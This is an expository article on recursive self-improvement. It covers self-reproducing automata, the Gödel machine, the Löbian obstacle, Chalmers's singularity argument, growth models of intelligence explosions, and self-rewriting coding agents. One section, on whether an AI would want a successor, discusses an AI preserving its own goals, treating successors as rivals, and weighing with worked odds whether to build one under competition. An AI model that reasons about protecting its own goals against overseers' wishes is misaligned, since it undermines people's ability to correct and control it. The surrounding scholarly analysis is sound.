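Let φ(*X*) be the description of a machine *X*. Von Neumann combined three devices:

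1. The constructor, *A*, reads φ(*X*) and builds *X*, using up the description as it goes.
2. The copier, *B*, turns one description into two.
3. The controller, *C*, has *B* copy φ(*X*) and *A* build *X* from one of the copies. It then attaches the other copy to *X* and releases the pair.

*X* can be any machine, including *A* + *B* + *C*. Given φ(*A* + *B* + *C*), the three devices build another set of themselves with its own description attached. The parent ends up without a description, but it can keep one if *B* makes three copies instead of two.

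The constructor follows the description, while the copier duplicates it without following it. If the machine used the description only as instructions, a complete plan would have to contain a plan of itself, which would have to contain another, without end. Biologists later found that living cells also use DNA both as instructions and as something to copy.

Now let the description include a fourth machine, *D*, which the parent doesn't have:

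(*A* + *B* + *C*) + φ(*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*) → (*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*) + φ(*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*)

The offspring can do everything the parent can, and also whatever *D* does. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that could both reproduce and perform useful tasks, which would grow more complex as the machines evolved. A random change to the description of *A*, *B* or *C* usually makes the next generation sterile, but later generations inherit a change to the description of *D*. The design is modular because the useful machinery can vary without damaging the machinery of reproduction.

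The offspring has more parts than its parent, but the parent already carried the description of *D*. Von Neumann therefore showed that construction needn't lose complexity, but not that a machine can design a better *D*. In this model, a new description has to come from an outside designer or a random mutation. In a later manuscript, he treated whether automata can evolve into more efficient types as a separate question, and said it needed a clearer definition of efficiency.

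Von Neumann also inferred that there is a threshold in the number of parts. Below it, a machine can make only simpler machines, and the lineage decays. Above it, machines can make others that are equally or more complex, and the process can become explosive, much like the critical atomic pile that Turing described soon afterwards. Von Neumann guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* formalizes the idea by assigning each entity a "generation rank", and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to descendant.

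The number of parts at the threshold depends on what counts as a part, and von Neumann warned that choosing parts as capable as whole organisms would make the problem trivial. Self-copying programs like those in the soups of random code can be very short because the computer provides the rest of the machinery for copying, but they can't build anything else. Human industry is presumably well above any such threshold, since people can build a great variety of machines once they have a description, but getting the description of a greater mind is harder for us than building from it.

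### Selecting what one could not have designed

In 1952 the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He argued that it could if it tried random moves and kept those that led to wins. Such a machine would not be limited to moves its designer had chosen, and it would learn which moves work from the results of its games. Its skill would therefore come from both the designer and the environment.

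Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) extended this to problems in general. Producing candidate answers is easy, because any long enough random sequence contains all of them. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, spell out a particular 13-symbol equation more than 100,000 times a second. Intelligence lies in selecting the right answers. A child who learns mathematics, for example, writes down fewer equations because they have learned to reject the wrong ones.

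A small selection can lead to a larger one. Suppose a man chooses which of two plumbers to call, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby compared this with a stoker who runs a factory by shoveling coal into its furnace. Most of the energy comes from the coal rather than the stoker. Similarly, most of the secretary's 15.6 bits come from the directory, which other people compiled.

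Ashby had built a small machine on this principle, the *homeostat*. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles weren't stable at the centre, the machine changed its internal settings at random until they were. He had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed.

The obvious difficulty is search time. If a solution has 1,000 components with 100 options each, testing every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe. But if each component can be tested separately, there are only 100,000 options to test, which would take a little over a day at one test per second. Ashby thought many real problems divide at least partly in this way. The modules in the NK model shorten the search for the same reason.

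His method also needs a test for success. The rules of chess provide one, so a weak player can tell that a machine has beaten a champion. It is less clear what test would identify a mind with better judgement than its maker's about politics or philosophy, where the maker may be unable to tell a deep answer from a plausible mistake. Kelly's first kind of mind can identify a greater one, so if it can also generate and test many candidates, it may obtain a greater mind without designing one.

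### The limit on information

There is one precise sense in which a maker must match what it makes. If a program *p* runs without any input and outputs *x*, then *p* is a description of *x*. The Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, the length of its shortest description, therefore satisfies

*K*(*x*) ≤ |*p*| + *c*

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *p* or *x*. A closed program can't output anything much more complex than itself.

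Many generations add little information to a closed lineage. The first program and the number *n* are enough to describe the *n*th successor. A number up to a million takes about 20 bits to write, so even the millionth successor can contain only about 20 bits more information than the first program, plus a small overhead.

A short program can print every possible string of 1,000 bits, and one of those strings might encode an excellent design. But picking out that string generally takes about 1,000 more bits of information. This is the mathematical form of Ashby's point about the air molecules.

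The limit on complexity leaves a lot of room for improvement, because a system can become more capable without becoming more complex. A record of a million coin tosses is very complex but useless. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but no computer could run it long enough to make the first move. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess, played against itself, and learned to beat the strongest existing chess program. Its trained network contained millions of numbers, but the training program and the random numbers it used were enough to describe them all. Most of the gain came from search and running time, which turned that short description into a system that could choose a good move quickly.

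A system can also take in data from outside. If it reads a million bits, the limit on its successor's complexity rises by up to a million bits. Random bits can raise the limit just as much, but they improve the successor only if something selects the useful ones.

The limit does prevent a closed lineage from ever producing a predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity much greater than that of its first member, because Legg showed that such general predictors have to be complex themselves. This matters little for most purposes, since the troublesome sequences are practically impossible to compute.

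### What self-revision can compute

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that a program can't enlarge the class of yes-or-no problems it can solve in principle by rewriting itself, even if it also rewrites the part that does the rewriting. Suppose the system has access to some resource *A*, such as a source of answers to a particular kind of question. A fixed program with access to *A* could simulate the whole sequence of computable revisions, so any final solver can't decide anything that was undecidable with *A* at the start. Adding a resource *E* extends the class only to the problems a program can solve with *A* and *E* together.

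For example, no ordinary program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, and neither can any successor that an ordinary program computes. However, the class includes every problem a system could solve with unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't grow when the system learns to answer in a second what used to take it a billion years. Lu therefore doesn't claim that practical improvement has a limit.

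Lu also asks when a system that has learned from a teacher no longer needs one. His learner knows that the answers follow a parity rule, which says yes when an odd number of the facts on a list are true, but it doesn't know which facts are on the list. Suppose the possible facts are whether each of the last three binary digits of a number is 1, and the true rule uses the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers no, yes and yes. A rule that uses only the third digit from the right gives the same three answers but is wrong about 1. The answer for 6 added no information because the first two answers already determined it. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, it can identify the rule and answer correctly for every number from then on.

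The guarantee depends on knowing the family of possible rules. Lu proves that no ordinary program can work out, for every computable family of this kind, which questions would be enough. In one of his experiments, learners that stopped asking once their predictions looked stable still had too high an error rate in 193 of 600 trials. So a system may gain an ability from outside and keep it, but be unable to tell whether it has learned enough to replace the teacher.

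### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and its utility, such as the expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

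The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the comparison accounts for better rewrites the machine might find later.

Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. It finds a rewrite of itself that earns 2 points an hour but deletes the part that searches for rewrites, so switching would yield 200 points. If ten more hours of search would produce a version that earns 5 points an hour, waiting would yield 10 + 450 = 460 points, so no sound proof could show that switching is better. But if the rewrite kept the search running at the same speed, switching would yield 20 + 450 = 470 points, and the machine should switch as soon as it can prove this.

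Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal and that the machine doesn't get stuck at local maxima. On Kelly's landscape, such a mind couldn't be trapped by its type. But the optimality is relative to the axioms, the initial search method and the available resources. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and that some environments make every such proof impossible. In those environments the machine would never rewrite itself, so it would be as stuck as a hill-climber at a local maximum.

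He replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. This seems wrong, because people can improve things without proofs. Engineers adopt a new alloy because samples survive testing, and natural selection also works without proofs. A proof about a machine's utility could account for uncertainty, but its axioms would have to describe the world well enough to show how tests bear on future performance. Working systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the one in Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, rely on test results instead of proofs.

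### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem that a system that insists on proof would face in building a successor that reasons as it does. The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any consistent theory *T* strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If *T* proves the statement "if *T* proves *p*, then *p* is true", then *T* also proves *p*.

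Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose mathematicians could prove, within their own theory, the seemingly harmless claim that if the hypothesis is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem would then give them a proof of the hypothesis, even if it were false. So a sound theory can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

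The obstacle for a machine then goes as follows:

1. A parent takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.
3. It can't check the successor's actions one by one in advance, because a more capable successor will think of actions that the parent hasn't.
4. It therefore needs a general proof that any action *T* proves safe really is safe.
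5. If *T* contained that proof, then by Löb's theorem *T* would also prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.

So if *T* is sound, the parent can't find the proof it needs. The parent's rule therefore forbids building the successor, even if the successor is sound and building it is a good idea. Adding an axiom that the old theory is sound produces a stronger theory, which can prove the old theory's soundness but cannot prove its own.

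A parent with a stronger theory can therefore build a successor with a weaker one. If a lineage starts 100 levels above ordinary arithmetic and drops one level each generation, it reaches the bottom after 100 generations. This is von Neumann's decay, except that each successor has weaker reasoning instead of fewer parts.

### Ways round the obstacle

Restricting the machine to short proofs doesn't remove the problem, since Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. One solution, which Nik Weaver suggests in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is to make the successor an assistant that proves theorems but can't act on its own, so the parent never has to accept all its future decisions at once. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding changes to certain parts of the code. The drawbacks are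 that the lineage can't freely improve the protected parts, and a fast successor has to wait for a slower parent to approve each action.

Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three standard conditions on belief and sentences that can refer to themselves. The conditions are that an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. Many standard models of rational agents in philosophy, economics and computer science meet all three conditions and become inconsistent once they allow self-reference. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. Any logic that keeps self-reference but avoids the theorem must give up at least one of the conditions in some cases, so the agent loses an inference that people would ordinarily accept.

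A third approach replaces proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say one agent trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance. A property *tiles* if an agent with that property has no motive to change it in its later selves, as when one tile repeats across a floor.

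An agent could choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. If it chooses its responses to all situations at once, and its results depend only on its outward behaviour, it has no reason to modify itself, because any plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. But no practical agent can settle every decision in advance, and for one that did, the question of whether to trust its later decisions would not arise.

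If the agent instead decides one situation at a time, it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and remembers the rules but not its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability *q*, red is worth 5*q* and green is worth 10(1 − *q*), so it chooses red whenever *q* is above ⅔. An agent like this would benefit from modifying itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that it has no motive to do so only by assuming that these traps don't occur, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their results, which they present as sketches, also concern keeping an agent as it is, whereas a lineage that improves has to change some things and keep others.

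A maker can still build a better mind, because this obstacle applies only to makers that demand proof. People have children and write software without such proof. But without it, a maker can't be sure its goals will last over many generations. If each successor has a 99% chance of keeping the first system's goals, and failures are independent, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations.

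### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers gave the most careful version of Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at or above the human level, by "AI+" a system more intelligent than any person, and by "AI++" a system as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
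2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Every premise is conditional on there being no *defeater*, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution, an unintelligent process, produced human minds, so it would be surprising if intelligent people could never do the same. These arguments make AI plausible, but evolution took place over billions of years and across an entire planet.

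The second premise depends on the method that produces the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level minds, but getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a perfect emulation of a person is only as intelligent as that person, although it might run faster. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since people can write better programs, train systems on more data or run evolution for longer.

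Chalmers's second premise follows if the first AI comes from an extendible method, people can extend that method, and extending it produces a system above the human level. The last condition can fail if the method stops being extendible at some point, as when a system that learns by imitating experts has no better experts left to imitate. On a rugged landscape, a method can also keep improving a system's existing abilities without producing those needed to build a successor.

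The third premise requires the steps to continue. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any person. If its maker could produce something significantly more intelligent than itself, then AI₁, being a better designer, should be able to do the same, and so should its successor, AI₂. This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 25th is more than ten times as capable as the starting point. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, capability levels off about 21% above the starting point.

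In defence of the thesis, Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities may be fairly small on some scales, but Turing helped to invent the computer. Chalmers also says the argument could fail if intelligence has a limit, if returns diminish, or if people are at a point from which no more intelligent system is within reach. The last possibility is essentially Kelly's doubt about humans.

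Chalmers's argument requires only that some ability *G*, which could be skill at AI research, amplifies itself, so that systems with more *G* can make systems with still more, and that other abilities people care about tend to rise with it. The argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, so it is compatible with many kinds of mind. But its conclusion covers only the abilities that do rise with *G*, and systems that keep getting better at AI research might not get better at diplomacy.

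### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an explosion requires growth rates we have little reason to expect. He considers the hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence, and thinks Chalmers's comparison with Turing doesn't provide it. A proportion that holds between two people might not hold over the much larger range the argument covers.

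He also points out that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An AI could increase research effort by running many copies of itself, without waiting for new researchers to grow up. Growth equations can be used to study whether effort would then rise faster than the difficulty. Even if it did, progress might depend on something that more researchers can't speed up, such as building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment. Thorstad argues that a process with many parts tends to be held back by its slowest one, and that energy and materials are finite. These are persuasive reasons to doubt that progress would be fast, but a physical limit could still be far above the human level.

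Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the units. On the Elo scale used in chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Nobody knows which unit is right for intelligence, which makes the proportionality thesis as hard to support as to refute.

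Thorstad's position allows for a slow chain of successors, which would still continue the process Kelly asked about. If each mind took fifty years to build one slightly better than itself, there would be no explosion, but the chain would still be bootstrapping in the strong sense.

### Whether a capable mind would want a successor

One of Chalmers's defeaters is that a system able to build a greater one may not want to. The law professor Peter Salib makes the case for this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People worry that an AI more capable than themselves might have different goals and act against them. Salib argues that an AI would have the same reason to worry about its successor, because unless it could ensure that the successor shared its goals, it would be creating a powerful rival.

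Good's answer to the story of the reluctant machine was that it could improve itself instead. That doesn't avoid this problem, since the changed version might have different goals from the original. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI reasons both to improve itself and to keep its goals as they are. These reasons conflict if improving itself puts its goals at risk.

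Whether an AI should build a successor depends on how likely the successor is to be loyal and on what the AI can achieve without one. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60% of what it wants on its own, 90% with a loyal successor and nothing with a disloyal one. It should build the successor only if the chance of loyalty is above two thirds. But if a rival is about to build a successor, and this would cut the 60% to 20% without changing the other figures, a chance above about 22% is enough. Competition can therefore lead a cautious AI to take a risk it would otherwise refuse, unless the competitors can make and enforce an agreement not to build successors.

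An AI might also be better placed than people to build a successor that shares its goals. It could inspect its own code, test thousands of copies and make small, reversible changes. A goal such as maximising the number in a particular register would be much easier to copy into a successor than a person's values. However, a system can read a network's numbers without understanding them, and one that learned its goals may not be able to state them. Small changes can also add up to a large change in goals, as the 37% figure illustrates.

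Salib's argument also assumes that the AI has lasting goals, anticipates the danger and is free to refuse. A system that only carries out the tasks people give it might help build its successor without considering what the successor will want. Understanding the danger also does not guarantee restraint. People have kept trying to build machines more intelligent than themselves despite decades of warnings that they might lose control of such machines.

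Even if most capable minds declined to build successors, a few willing ones could be enough to continue the process. If 99 out of 100 equally capable systems refuse and one agrees, every system in the next generation comes from the one that agreed. If willingness is heritable, it will be more common in that generation than in the previous one.

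## Models of how a chain of successors grows or stalls

If a mind is able and willing to build a better successor, the chain that follows could speed up, keep a steady pace or slow almost to a stop, depending on how each gain affects the next. Researchers study these outcomes with equations from the economics of growth.

### The standard equation

Let *A* be a number that measures how capable the latest system is. The standard equation makes the rate of improvement proportional to *A* raised to a power *r*:

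d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *t* is time and *k* is a positive constant. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

- If *r* is ½, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes almost 23 years.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year, which is exponential growth.
- If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The times are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to two years, so *A* passes every finite value before the two years are over.

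In the last case the curve has a *vertical asymptote*, a date at which it would reach infinity. This happens whenever *r* is above 1, although with *r* at 1.1 the date is about 15 years away. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The claim is only that the curve may fit part of the growth, until something the equation omits becomes important.

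The usual way to derive *r* comes from *semi-endogenous growth theory*, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In his model, *A* is the stock of technology and *L* is the number of researchers:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argued from the history of chips. With a fixed number of researchers, *A* is raised to a power below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

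Now suppose that AI systems can do the research as well as people can, and let *A* be their efficiency, so that a fixed amount of computing power, or *compute*, *C* runs *CA* AI researchers. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(1 + λ − β)

So *r* is 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 1.62. If β is 0.5, doubling *A* also multiplies the growth from a given effort by 0.71. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 15% with each doubling. If β is 0.9 instead, the growth rate falls by about 13%.

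In this derivation the systems become cheaper to run but not more intelligent, and Ord calls the result a labour explosion. A million copies of a competent researcher may do a lot of research without any of them being a greater mind in Kelly's sense. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But that assumes they can build a more intelligent successor, which Kelly wasn't willing to assume even of people.

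### Generation time

In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses a power of *A*. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* log *A* instead, *A* squares itself in equal periods. A system that goes from 10 to 100 in one year reaches 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third. The growth rate keeps rising, but *A* is finite on every date. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other. Ord admits that few equations behave this way, and that a small amount of duplicated work could rule them out.

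Growth without an asymptote becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each generation needs. A system usually can't help build its successor until its own design and training are finished, so capability rises in steps. Ord calls the time taken by each cycle the *generation time*.

Suppose the first generation takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months, so infinitely many generations fit into a year. If each adds just one point of capability, capability grows without limit as month 12 approaches.

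Now suppose every generation takes six months and adds the square of the current capability, *A*. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two years. There is never an asymptote, because only finitely many generations fit before any date. If capability instead grew continuously at a rate of *A*² per six months, it would reach an asymptote after three months, before the first successor was finished.

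Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains to add up without limit. The generation times can approach zero and still have an infinite sum if they shrink too slowly. For example, suppose the *n*th generation takes 6/*n* months, so the first three take 6, 3 and 2 months. A thousand generations then take 45 months in total and a million take 86, and the total keeps growing without limit.

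Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. In seconds, a system can revise its *scaffold*, the program code and prompts around the model, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He sketches a lineage that speeds up while machines take over the research, grows exponentially at a fast rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and then levels off. If the minimum were a week and each generation were 10% more capable than the last, capability would grow about 140-fold in a year of exponential growth.

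His result therefore limits the shape of the growth curve more than it limits the danger. He points out that AI that made research only ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year, without any asymptote.

### Estimates of the returns

Most researchers report the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if efficiency has grown steadily, because the extra effort must then have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

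Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) applied this reasoning to AI that fully automates AI research. It concluded that the returns were probably high enough for progress to keep accelerating from better software alone, with no new chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and collects earlier ones, including figures from Ege Erdil and colleagues and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

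| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

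Most of these ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also aren't independent. Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on earlier work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Compute also grew along with the number of researchers in these years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute.

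A ratio above 1 doesn't determine how far the acceleration would go. Davidson and Houlden accounted for how far software is from its limits, and guessed that there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

### The compute bottleneck

AIs that do research need compute to run experiments as well as to run themselves. If the supply of compute is fixed, ten times as many AI researchers can't run ten times as many experiments, though they might plan each one better. Whether software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

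Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measured this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, σ is the percentage by which firms increase their compute per researcher. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, as before, the outcomes are:

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that *r* is still 1.2, and growth is explosive.
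- If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, *r* falls to 0.85.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed compute eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are, and *r* falls to 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, firms used far more of it per employee, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. But larger models may also require larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments nearly as large as the best models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

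It is hard to choose between the two results. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. But the second estimate has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

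Training compute may also be a bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, a lineage with a fixed supply of chips will eventually find ideas it can't use.

### Whether the loop sustains itself now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether current AI systems speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the self-improvement loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

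The first quantity is the return to research, which they set at 1 because they take both research effort and algorithmic efficiency to triple each year. The second is how much each gain in capability increases research effort. The third is how much capability rises with efficiency, and they estimate that efficiency has to grow about 2.7-fold to add 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The threshold for the second quantity is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point.

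Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point a model gains actually raises research effort by about 9%. They derive this from Anthropic, whose best available models gained 16 points between early 2025 and 2026. By the end of that period, its engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which raises research effort by 48%, but the next doubling needs 100% more effort. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

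The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of development. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. They also expect AI's real contribution to rise, since better models have recently helped researchers much more than early ones did.

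If the loop becomes self-sustaining, it may not stay that way. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first. Chalmers's argument left the same possibility open.

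Tadepalli's model addresses a different weakness of the standard equation, which implies that enough first-year students could outperform any brilliant researcher. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much compute it needs for each one, and finds that an explosion needs fast progress in both. Reducing the compute per task still leaves people to do the tasks AI can't, while automating more tasks spreads the same compute over more work.

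He estimated the return on automation at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and used the table's 1.07 for the return on efficiency. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out compute for experiments. His result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion because he asks where recent rates of progress would eventually lead, not whether today's systems already help enough.

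### One number for a mind

In the standard equation, two lineages with the same *A* have the same future, even if they are organised differently. This is close to Kelly's ladder, but without the gaps that a mind might fail to cross. Since *k* is positive, *A* keeps rising whatever *r* is, so a lineage can slow down but never stop. Even with *r* at −1, *A* grows as the square root of time.

Ord's more general equations include this assumption as an explicit condition that the rate of improvement is above zero at every level of *A*. He also considers equations with a ceiling, which might come from the limits of neural networks, a lack of training data or faults in the first system. But a ceiling at a given level of *A* applies to every lineage that follows the equation, whereas a local optimum stops only the lineages that reach it. In the four-design example of the NK model, the climber at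 00 was stuck with a fitness of 0.6, but a climber at 01, with a fitness of only 0.3, could step to 0.8, so no equation in fitness alone can describe both.

The more detailed models have the same limitation. Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and assumes that a system can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. This rules out jagged abilities, or a short task that a whole lineage never learns to do. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI researchers draw on existing ideas as human researchers do, which lets them use the human record to predict what AI would do. If minds differ in type, AI might find ideas that people have missed or run out of ideas sooner, either of which would change β.

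It also matters what *A* measures. Ord gives the example of measuring a system by how long it works between mistakes. As its accuracy goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, it makes one mistake in 10, 100 and then 1,000 tasks. If it reaches 100%, this measure becomes infinite, but the system has only mastered one kind of task. So even a real asymptote in some measure wouldn't prove that a lineage had produced a greater mind in general.

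A model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty comes closer to describing a lineage that gets stuck. It treats improvements as apples on a tree, and AI can reach only those below a certain height. Abundant AI labour would pick the low apples quickly, and progress would then slow until something could reach higher. But the model still ranks improvements on a single scale of difficulty, so the obstacle is a gap in Kelly's ladder that a more capable system of the same type could cross.

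## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite themselves

Experiments can show a lineage getting stuck while a less capable one keeps improving, a pattern growth equations can't describe, if they follow many lineages and record which member produced which. Since 2025, several teams have run such experiments with *coding agents*, AI systems that read, write and run programs.

A coding agent consists of a foundation model, which is a large neural network trained on broad data, and a scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around it. An agent that is good at programming can therefore rewrite its own scaffold. In the usual design, an agent edits a copy of its scaffold and leaves the model unchanged. A separate program then tests the resulting child agent on coding tasks and stores it in an archive with a record of its parent. Any agent in the archive may produce more children later, so the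 archive grows into a family tree.

Before deciding what to change, an agent also reads the logs of tasks it failed, which give it more information than the overall score that guides natural selection.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests. Their first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, each round went like this:

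1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many working children lowers it, but the chance is never zero.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its code.
4. The system tries the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising children go on to a total of 200.
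5. Children that run and can still edit code enter the archive. The system discards the rest.

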